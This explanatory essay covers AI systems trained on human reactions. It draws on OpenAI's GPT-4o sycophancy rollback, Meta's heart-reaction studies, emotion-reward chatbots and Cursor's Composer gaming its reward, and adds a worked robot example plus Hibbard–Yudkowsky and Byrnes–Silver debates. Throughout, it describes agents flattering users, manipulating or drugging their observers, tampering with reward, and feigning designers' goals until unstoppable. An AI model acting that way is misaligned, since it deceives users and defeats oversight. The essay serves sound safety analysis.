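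Before release, automated tests of the model's behaviour found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

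OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Meta's experiment is better evidence than OpenAI's case about what a reaction reward does. Meta randomly assigned users to three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, so the weight probably caused the extra hearts. But Han and colleagues report only one model at each weight, so differences between training runs could explain some of the result. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its post-mortem reports no comparison with a version without the thumbs ratings. OpenAI's view that the ratings contributed is informed, but it has not isolated their effect.

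OpenAI's post-mortem shows how a bad update can get through a company's checks. The update had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user tests tracked the same kind of rating, among other measures. Those ratings were likely to be good whether or not the answers had improved. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted heart reactions to help decide which models to release, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

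### Whether people's ratings reward flattery

OpenAI's explanation depends on users giving better ratings to agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets in which people had picked the chatbot answer they preferred. The team used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

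The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements published by Anthropic, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. People also often preferred agreement when the user was right, and agreeing with a correct user is not a fault in a chatbot.

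The averages combine very different results. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this difference depends partly on who rates the answers and what the designers ask them to judge. People who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT are probably more like Chatbot Arena voters, since both rate a chatbot they are using. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that people are especially likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake in the question.

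Even if a reward model's preference for agreement is weak on average, it can be strong on particular questions. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

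They then had a program generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the others. More optimization therefore makes flattery worse on the questions where human ratings encourage it, but not on every question.

### Rewards from simulated emotions

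Some developers now replace human reactions with the emotions of a simulated person. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this at Tencent in *RLVER* to train a chatbot for emotional support. A second language model simulates a person with a personality, a problem and a goal for the conversation. After each of the chatbot's replies, this model estimates how the person would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward for the whole conversation, which lasts at most ten turns, is the final score divided by 100.

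The method raised a small model's average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the higher score mainly shows that the chatbot had learned to please that simulator. During training, the chatbot began to use more praise and empathy but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move towards genuine empathy. They note that the higher scores did not simply come from longer replies, and argue that a wide range of simulated users makes reward hacking less likely. But the chatbot could still have learned other shortcuts, such as telling people that they did nothing wrong.

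Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested that shortcut in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They noticed that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Starting from the same small model as Wang and colleagues, they trained versions with this share set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They gave each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

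Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. After training with no validation-seeking users, the figure was 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users added 3 to 4 points on average, although individual training runs varied a lot.

Asking the model for honesty made little difference. Across the six runs in which 24.6% or 50% of users were validation-seeking, the share of at-fault posters that the model cleared rose by 12.7 percentage points when posters made no request, and by 11.1 points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong.

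Users' opening messages gave the model little indication of who wanted reassurance, and it learned to reassure everyone more readily. It could still tell the two groups of posters apart about as well as before, but became more lenient with both. Standard tests of empathy and sycophancy did not detect the change. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model gave its approval mostly to users who wanted it, much as other models have learned to single out susceptible users.

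A less direct reward did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by another model, which could not see what the user privately wanted. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% and 0% validation-seeking users fell only from 17.4 points to 13.1. The rating model could still read the user's replies, which probably showed how pleased the user was.

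These experiments used one family of simulated users and tested single replies to posts in English. They show that the mix of users can cause this kind of leniency, but not how strong the effect would be with real people.

Emotion rewards can also teach useful behaviour. In an example from *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the shop's limit is 14 days. The untrained model repeats the policy until the customer is angrier than at the start. The trained model acknowledges how the customer feels, asks what is wrong and offers a solution within the policy, which the customer accepts.

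Agreeing with a user doesn't always please them, even when the user is simulated. In a conversation from *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026), an RLVER-trained model endorses a user's hostile view of a conflict, and the emotion score falls to 10. The untrained model gives broad relationship advice and reaches 45. Both examples are single conversations, so they don't show how often such results occur.

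### How companies use reactions now

Another team at Meta trained programs to predict users' reactions but decided against using the predictions directly as a reward, because it concluded that they were too easy to exploit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's work on 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The predicted reactions included hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

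Some of their reasons match what happened with hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. They also tended to wait for the final answer instead of rating a clarifying question. A model that learned from those ratings would therefore favour long answers over useful questions.

Nie and colleagues instead take their main reward from trained annotators, who compare replies and choose the more engaging one. They use predicted thumbs-up ratings and predicted continuation only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies, and the chatbot learns to imitate the highest-ranked ones. This limits how far the chatbot can optimize for reactions, but choosing the highest-scoring replies is still a form of optimization, as Shapira and colleagues showed in their test with multiple answers. Other researchers have proposed stricter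 constraints, such as rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

Using annotators did not prevent every failure. The reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on real user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%. But in a live test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot may be exploiting errors in the reward model.

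However, some odd habits have causes other than the reward. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them could not raise the chatbot's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes a similar problem in Composer, a coding agent that the company trains on interactions with real users. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask fewer questions, because users tended to send hearts when a conversation was ending. Both systems learned to ask as many questions as the reward favoured, whether or not the user needed to be asked.

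Composer also learned to make invalid requests to tools, such as an incorrectly written command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained such requests, so those attempts did not count against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

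## Why the agent can gain by changing the person

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because its users already tended to send hearts at the end of a conversation. But an agent may also earn more by changing the person, so that she reacts more warmly to the same work, or to no work at all. The argument that this can happen has four premises:

1. The agent's return includes a signal that depends on the observer's state, meaning her mood, beliefs and expectations.
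2. The agent can change that signal in some way other than doing the task well.
3. At least one of these ways brings a higher return than simply doing the task, even after counting what it costs.
4. Training or planning finds it, and the agent does it.

If all four premises are true of an agent, it will influence its observer. Anyone who doubts this has to dispute at least one premise, and each is easier to defend for some systems than for others.

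### Counting smiles as reward

The combined reward makes the first premise true by definition, because it adds w·h to the reward for the task. But designers don't have to use this formula. Software could treat the owner's smiles as clues to what she wants and reward the robot only for achieving that. Or the robot could learn from a frozen reward model, as Nayak and colleagues' off-road robot did.

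The argument doesn't apply to every agent that learns from people. A frozen reward model keeps people's later reactions out of the reward, but only until the developer trains a new one. If the data for the new model come from people who have been using the agent, any change in those people can affect the next version's reward.

Designers also have a practical reason to keep the smiles in, because frequent reward can speed up learning. But Marklund and colleagues quote Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who advise in their reinforcement learning textbook against using reward to tell an agent how to achieve a goal. They warn that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. A smile for each plate the robot carries rewards a subgoal.

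The second premise is false, or nearly so, for agents that can do very little, such as Broekens's simulated robot. A household robot that can talk has many more options, such as telling jokes, lowering its owner's expectations or making her feel guilty for frowning. Every action a chatbot takes is a message to the person whose reactions count toward its reward.

Good work also changes the observer, sometimes in a way that lowers the agent's reward. If a robot's owner gets used to clean tables, she may smile at them less often. Ho and colleagues' virtual dog similarly got smaller rewards once it had mastered its task. The robot could get more smiles again by sometimes leaving the table dirty, so that its owner appreciates a clean one.

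### Drawing the routes to the reward

A diagram can help a designer find such routes before building anything. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are labelled nodes joined by arrows. A square node is a decision the agent makes, a diamond is something it tries to maximize, and a circle is anything else that matters. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that the node it starts from can directly affect the node it points to. Arrows can't form a loop or leave a diamond.

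A simple diagram of the household robot has five nodes: its decision, the task outcome, the observer's state, her expression and the reward. The arrows between them create three routes from the decision to the reward:

- **Decision → task outcome → reward.** The robot clears the table and earns points for it.
- **Decision → task outcome → expression → reward.** The owner sees the clear table and smiles.
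- **Decision → observer's state → expression → reward.** The robot puts her in a good mood, and she smiles.

The designer added the smile to the reward for the sake of the second route, and the third came with it.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if controlling that variable is a means of getting more reward. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), uses the shorter name "control incentive". To test for one, start with a policy that maximizes the agent's expected return. Then pick some other decision, d, and imagine that the variable takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else still follows from the original policy. The agent has a control incentive if this changes its expected return:

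expected return with X as d would have left it ≠ expected return

Here X is the variable, such as the observer's state. If several policies are equally good, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

A first check doesn't require knowing the size of any effect. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the result also covers a robot that acts many times.

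The owner's state lies on such a path, so the diagram allows a control incentive on it. It also allows one on the task outcome, which is what the designer wanted. There can be no control incentive on the owner's upbringing, because no arrow runs to it from the robot's decision. This is true even though her upbringing may affect how often she smiles, and the robot would benefit from changing it if it could. There is also no control incentive on side effects that don't affect the reward. For example, the robot's motor may keep annoying the neighbours, but the robot has no incentive to annoy them if their mood doesn't change its reward.

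Everitt and colleagues apply the test to software that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the software could earn more reward by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing *can* affect another, but the effect may be zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses these diagrams only to rule incentives out. If the designer has drawn the arrows correctly and no path runs through the owner's state, even a much more capable robot has nothing to gain by changing that state. If there is a path, the designer still needs numbers to find out whether influencing the owner would be worth the robot's effort.

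### When influence pays

Doing the job is often the easiest way to please someone. Charming the owner takes time that the robot could spend clearing the table, and she may realize what it is doing. So whether the third premise holds depends on how much time and effort influence takes, how well it works and how long the effect lasts.

Suppose the robot serves its owner for a fixed number of evenings, later reward counts in full, and the weight w is 1. On an evening when it clears the table, it earns 1 point for the task and she smiles with probability 0.6, so it can expect 1.6 points. It could instead spend the first two evenings on jokes and compliments and leave the table uncleared. It earns nothing on those evenings, but from then on she smiles with probability 0.95 every evening, whatever the robot does.

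Over N evenings, the expected returns are:

work throughout: 1.6 × N

influence first, then work: 1.95 × (N − 2)

| Evenings | Work throughout | Influence first, then work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.85 |
| 11 | 17.6 | 17.55 |
| 12 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 93.6 |

By influencing the person, the robot loses 3.2 points at the start but gains an extra 0.35 points on each later evening, so influence gives it a higher total from 12 evenings on.

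The robot still clears the table after it has won the owner over, because doing so earns 1 point whether or not she smiles. Over 50 evenings she gets 48 clean tables instead of 50, which is a small loss. But the designer added her smile to help the robot learn the task, and it can no longer do that because it no longer depends on whether the robot clears the table.

The outcome is much worse if the reward also accounts for battery use and wear. Suppose the designer subtracts 1.2 points from the environmental reward for these each time the robot clears the table. The job alone is now worth −0.2 points, and the robot does it only because the chance of a smile raises the total to 0.4. Once the owner smiles anyway, the robot gets 0.75 points per evening for working and 0.95 for doing nothing, so it stops working.

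Influence also becomes the better plan with far fewer evenings in this version. Over three evenings, working throughout is still better, by 1.2 points to 0.95. Over four, working throughout brings 1.6 points, while two evenings of influence followed by two of idleness bring 1.9. With four or more evenings, the robot's best plan never includes clearing the table. The risk is therefore greater for a designer who relies on praise to make a job worth doing than for one who uses it as a bonus.

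An obvious precaution is to make smiles count for less. In the first version, where work costs nothing, influence pays when:

N > (2 + 1.9w) ÷ 0.35w

| Weight w | Influence pays from |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 evenings |
| 0.5 | 17 evenings |
| 0.1 | 63 evenings |
| 0.01 | 577 evenings |

A smaller weight delays the switch to influence but doesn't prevent it. Influence has a fixed penalty and brings a gain every evening, so the total gain eventually exceeds the penalty at any weight above zero. In the version where work has a penalty of 1.2, however, lowering the weight below about 0.7 makes the switch happen sooner, at three evenings instead of four, because it also reduces the value of working.

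Discounting makes a low weight more useful. If the robot serves its owner indefinitely and work carries no penalty, the robot gains by influencing them at w = 1 only when the discount factor is above about 0.906. At a discount factor of 0.95, any weight below about 0.38 removes the gain.

The example also assumes that influence always works and never wears off. If the effect fades, the robot has to start again, and in the first version it gains only if the effect of each round of compliments lasts at least ten evenings. If the work carries a 1.2-point penalty, two evenings are enough. The owner might also resent the compliments and never smile again. In the first version, over a long enough period, the robot still gains on average from trying to influence the owner as long as the chance of this is below about 37%.

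The numbers are invented, but they show why an agent with a control incentive may not act on it. With only five evenings, the robot does best by working throughout. It still has a control incentive on the owner's state, because its return would rise from 8 to 9.05 if she changed after two evenings and the robot lost no working time. The robot leaves her alone because the working time it would lose by changing her would lower its return by more than the change would raise it.

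### Whether a trained agent follows the reward

The fourth premise is the hardest to settle. Training uses reward to adjust an agent, but the resulting agent doesn't have to want reward, just as people don't always want what their brains find rewarding. So even if influencing the person would raise the robot's return, the robot might not try it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains the distinction in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Many agents have a reward function, which scores what has happened, and a learned value function, which estimates how good a plan is before the agent tries it and so determines whether the plan goes ahead. Byrnes gives the example of a person who never takes an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they expect to dislike being addicted. Similarly, a robot that has only earned smiles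 by clearing tables may have learned to value clear tables. It would then give a low score to a plan that leaves the plates where they are.

The reward hypothesis doesn't answer this objection. The hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward. Even if reward can express any goal, an agent trained on a reward won't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal.

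A better reply is that the agent doesn't need to want reward. If the robot happens to compliment someone and gets a smile, training will make compliments more common, whatever the robot values. In the same way, Meta's chatbot could learn to say goodbye without planning to collect hearts. This works best when the reward comes quickly, though. A robot that learns by trial and error is unlikely to find a strategy that earns nothing for two evenings and then needs ten more to earn more overall than the alternative.

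An agent that plans ahead, like Knox and Stone's VI-TAMER, relies less on discovering by chance that it can gain by influencing its trainer. If such an agent had an accurate model of how people change, it could predict the gain without first trying to influence the trainer.

An agent whose values differ from its reward can still be unsafe. Byrnes regards this gap as a second way for things to go wrong, called goal misgeneralization, in which the agent's values match the reward during training but differ from it in new situations. The robot could have learned to value clear tables, but it could also have learned to value smiling faces, and then it might pursue smiles even after the designer stops rewarding them. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward and errors in the learned values could cancel out, but thinks this is unlikely.

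The fourth premise is therefore true of an ideal planner but uncertain for a trained agent. Whether it holds for such an agent depends on what the agent tries during training, how far into the future training counts reward, and what the agent has learned to value, so only experiments can show whether a given system will influence people.

### Hibbard's proposal to reward AI for human happiness

People began arguing over this incentive long before chatbots were trained on heart reactions. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using human happiness as the reward for machines far more intelligent than people. He wanted these machines to love people rather than be controlled by laws. Laws are always ambiguous, he argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), and a very intelligent machine might search them for loopholes like a lawyer.

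Under his plan, simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as reward.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against maximizing a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also suggested rewarding machines when people want to be with them, so that they would try to attract company without forcing themselves on anyone. But this reward also depends on the person's state, so a robot could earn more of it by driving away its owner's friends until she had nobody else to talk to.

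Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, objected in a May 2003 mailing-list message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply. Yudkowsky described two ways an AI could satisfy such a reward without improving anyone's life. It could give people a drug that makes them euphoric, or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He added that the design would appear to work until the AI had the power to do this and expected to win any fight over it.

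The mannequins exploit errors in the software that recognizes happiness. The drug instead changes the people, so the software may correctly detect that they look and sound happy.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would look further ahead than this. Its detailed model of the world would link happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and drug addiction with misery. He compared the machine to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich love for its mother. He said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

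This answer works against clumsy forms of influence. A machine that counts long-term happiness won't use a drug that brings a week of joy and years of misery. But foresight would also help the machine find a drug or an operation that keeps people smiling for life. Hibbard is repelled by the idea of drugging his wife because he cares about her, and his proposal depended on the machine learning the same kind of concern from a reward for happy expressions.

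Three years later, Yudkowsky discussed the proposal in a draft book chapter and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build software that recognized expressions better than people do, and that such software would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused the proposal with failed neural-network experiments by the US Army. In *Reply to AIRisk*, written the same year, he argued that reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means and doesn't commit a designer to any one algorithm.

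Better recognition software might solve the problem of the mannequins, though software that learns from examples of ordinary human faces may misclassify things unlike those examples, and a powerful AI could produce many such things. Better software would not solve the problem of the drug, because perfect software would correctly classify the drugged people as happy and the AI would get its reward.

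Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored his newer work. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had replaced the permanent recognizer with one that keeps learning. It would decide who is human and who is happy partly by whether the people it already recognized agreed. This gives people a continuing say in what counts as happiness. It also makes the reward depend partly on their agreement, so the AI could gain by changing their minds about what happiness is.

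In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher summarizes a related argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If an AI's goal is to make people smile, it could paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the designers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its designers would hate.

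Bostrom also answers Hibbard's appeal to intelligence. The AI may understand that its designers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the designers meant. It would take their intentions into account only when that served its goal, for example by pretending to share them until nobody could stop it.

Danaher is less sure how seriously to take such outlandish possibilities, which may or may not be likely for a very advanced AI. He also mentions critics who say the argument assumes a particular style of AI that nobody has to build. Both points concern how likely these outcomes are, and neither supports Hibbard's original claim that a reward for happy expressions would make a machine love people.

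Hibbard eventually gave up that claim. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he writes that his 2001 proposal might cause AI agents "to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". He illustrates this with a picture of a machine that first earns reward by helping a person and then operates on the person's brain so that it no longer has to help.

His revised design scores each possible future by what people think of it now, whereas the original scored it by how the people living in it would feel about it. Suppose the robot's owner would now rate an ordinary pleasant life 0.8 out of 1 and a life on a happiness drug 0.1, but would rate the drugged life 1.0 once she was on the drug. Under the original rule, the robot drugs her because 1.0 is more than 0.8. Under the new rule, it compares 0.8 with 0.1 and leaves her alone.

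To find these scores, the AI would learn a detailed model of each person by observation. It would then show the simulated person an interactive picture of a possible future and ask for a score between 0 and 1. Changing the real person later can't alter the answer, because the model represents her as she is now. In terms of the diagram, no arrow runs from the AI's decision to the observer whose opinion counts. Hibbard also has the AI give a score of zero for anyone who would be dead, instead of dropping that person from the average. This prevents the AI from raising the average by killing people who are hard to please, which he had worried about in 2001.

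The design needs an accurate model of every person, which nobody knows how to build. The AI would also produce the pictures of the future that it asks people to judge, so flattering pictures might win people's approval for a future they would hate. People's values also change for good reasons, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI to run the world forever according to out-of-date values, so he wants it to relearn people's values regularly. These updates would be built into the design, so the AI couldn't choose whether to make them. But each update would measure the values of people who had been living with the AI, so any influence it had already had on those values would be counted as part of their "present" values.

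### Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes using human reactions to correct the reward. Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the textbook that warns against rewarding subgoals. They predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. These agents would act in the world for months or years and get their reward from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks.

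Some of those results would be human reactions. Silver and Sutton distinguish between an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it and a person who eats the cake and says whether it is tasty. The eater reports how the cake actually tastes, while the expert is guessing, and an agent trained on the guesses can never learn that an odd-looking recipe is delicious. This is a strong case for learning from reactions, but doing so also gives the agent a reason to influence the eater, for instance by serving the cake when she is very hungry.

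Silver and Sutton suggest having a neural network choose and combine measurements to suit what the user has asked for, instead of having the agent maximize one fixed measurement. If she asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and step count. She then says how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels. The lower level maximizes the current combination, and the upper level looks for the combination that leads to the best feedback from the user.

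They see this as a safety benefit. An agent told to make paperclips could notice that people were becoming worried, and the system could change the agent's reward before the agent used up the world's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

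Silver made the same case on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes. He imagined a system that has the overall goal of supporting human well-being and understands people's "distress signals" and "happiness signals". If making too many paperclips began to cause distress, the system would switch to a different combination of measurements. He didn't claim to have the answers, and said that making this safe would need an enormous amount of research.

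Byrnes's objection is the one Hibbard eventually accepted. If happiness and distress signals are part of the reward, the AI can get a higher score by forcing people to give the right signals or by modifying people so that they do. The measurements on the lower level have similar weaknesses. An AI rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise endlessly.

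Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that the upper level would correct such behaviour. He answers that choosing between reward functions doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. He imagines a system that can weight 100 measurements in any way and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one can also view the human feedback as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the AI would then have a reason to influence the feedback.

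As the numerical example shows, the upper level can work only if it corrects the reward before the agent has much influence over the feedback. Before the robot influences its owner, her smiles depend on the table, so a system that monitored them could detect a fault and adjust the reward. Afterwards, she smiles on 95% of evenings even if the table is never clean, so the system would detect no problem. Early correction may be realistic for a fitness app whose user complains in the first week. It is less realistic for an agent that can change a person's standards gradually without causing any distress.

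An earlier theoretical paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), shows that an agent that learns a reward while pursuing it may deliberately push the learning in one direction or refuse to learn at all. For example, a robot that isn't sure whether its owner wants clean tables or cheerful company might steer her towards saying "company", because company is easier to provide. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. Nothing in Silver and Sutton's sketch ensures that the learning process is unriggable.

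Byrnes's broader conclusion is harder to establish. He argues that agents of this kind would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet has a reward function that would prevent this. He supports this with examples of how particular rewards could go wrong, and by arguing that a capable enough AI would anticipate its programmers' attempts to correct it. This doesn't prove that every possible reward would fail, and he thinks a solution probably exists. He also had to guess at some details of the two-level design, because the preprint describes it only briefly. He doesn't extend the claim to the chatbots of 2025, which he thinks got most of their behaviour from imitating human text.

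As a remedy, he considers rewarding the agent only for results in the near future, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent has little reason to spend time changing anyone. But it also can't plan a six-month training programme, and the ability to pursue long-term goals is one of the main things Silver and Sutton hope to gain.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes also quotes an earlier lecture in which Sutton, speaking about fears of AI in general, pointed out that the AIs people worry about don't exist yet. Sutton asked whether the threat comes from the machines or whether people project it onto them because they are unfamiliar. Byrnes responds that the preprint predicts what future agents will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that the same method can show what their rewards would encourage.

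## How this differs from good service, reward hacking, reward tampering and manipulation

A robot earns the same w points whether its owner smiles because her table is clean, because the robot told a good joke or because it drugged her tea. Researchers use several terms for reward that an agent earns in the wrong way, and they don't all define them alike, so one may call drugging the tea reward hacking and another may call it reward tampering. The choice of term matters because a term is often associated with a particular remedy.

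In good service, the robot does the work and the owner smiles when she sees the result. The robot has influenced her mood, and it may have done the work only to earn the smile, but it earned the smile by doing what she wanted. So neither influence nor an incentive to please is enough to make the robot's behavior a failure.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use it for an agent that gets high reward by exploiting flaws in how the designer specified the reward, whether or not its behaviour matches what the designer intended. They also apply the term to agents that interfere with the reward signal itself, which worries them most when a person is part of the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

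*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking, which happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The proxy is the reward the agent gets, and the true reward captures what the designer wants. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

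This is a very demanding standard. Suppose a properly cleaned table is worth 10 points of true reward and anything else is worth nothing. The combined reward adds 2 points for a smile whenever the table looks clear. Cleaning then earns 12 points, hiding the plates earns 2 and leaving them out earns 0. That seems safe, since the best behaviour is the same under both rewards. But compare two mediocre robots:

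| Robot | Combined reward per evening | True reward per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans one evening in ten, otherwise does nothing | 1.2 | 1 |
| Hides the plates every evening | 2 | 0 |

Going from occasional cleaning to constant hiding raises the combined reward and lowers the true one, so the combined reward is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues show that almost every proxy has this problem. Apart from the trivial case where a proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, if the agent can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that every policy scores the same. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If neither reward is constant and their weights are not in the same proportions, some change in those frequencies will raise one return and lower the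 other.

By this definition, practically any reward that includes smiles is hackable, but a particular agent may never hack it. In the example, a robot that trains until it reaches the best policy ends up cleaning every table. Still, because the reward is hackable, a rising score does not prove that the agent's work is improving.

### Reward tampering and wireheading

Everitt and colleagues use a narrower term, reward tampering, which they define as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. That process includes a program that computes the reward, the sensors that supply its information and often a way for the user to update the program. They divide tampering into two types.

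In reward function tampering, the agent influences the program that computes its reward by breaking a condition the designer relies on to make the program reward the right thing. The agent might edit the program's code, or it might distort the feedback that trains the program, which some researchers call feedback tampering.

In input tampering, the program stays the same but the agent feeds it misleading information. Some variation in what a camera sees is normal, since the view changes whenever a robot turns its head. The agent tampers when it changes how the sensor's readings relate to the facts that matter for the task, and the change is larger than the designer meant to allow.

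Everitt and colleagues illustrate both types with a simulated robot that should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the robot passes by them. The robot can avoid the user or step on tiles that change the program's settings. A robot that maximizes reward sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. In the other version, the robot can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and then look at the goal area.

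Exploiting a badly designed reward without touching the reward process is "gaming", which Everitt and colleagues exclude from reward tampering. But they also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the agent fools the reward program, so their boundary is not entirely sharp.

Wireheading is an older word with even less agreement about its meaning. It alludes to experiments from the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it, and forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues use it for an agent that changes its reward program or the program's output. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, the term also covers taking control of the sensors. The simulated agent can visit a tile that lets it replace every later reward with about 10¹⁶, the largest number the software can handle. *Does Self-Evaluation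 Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the term for any manipulation of the measurement process and treats it as a subset of reward hacking.

### Manipulation

Reward hacking and tampering are defined by what the agent does to its reward, and manipulation by what it does to a person. Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four properties that definitions draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) rather than choosing one definition.

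An agent has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Designers can look for such incentives with the causal influence diagrams described earlier. But an agent may never act on an incentive, and it can also manipulate people without one. For example, a chatbot may copy manipulative dialogue from novels in its training data.

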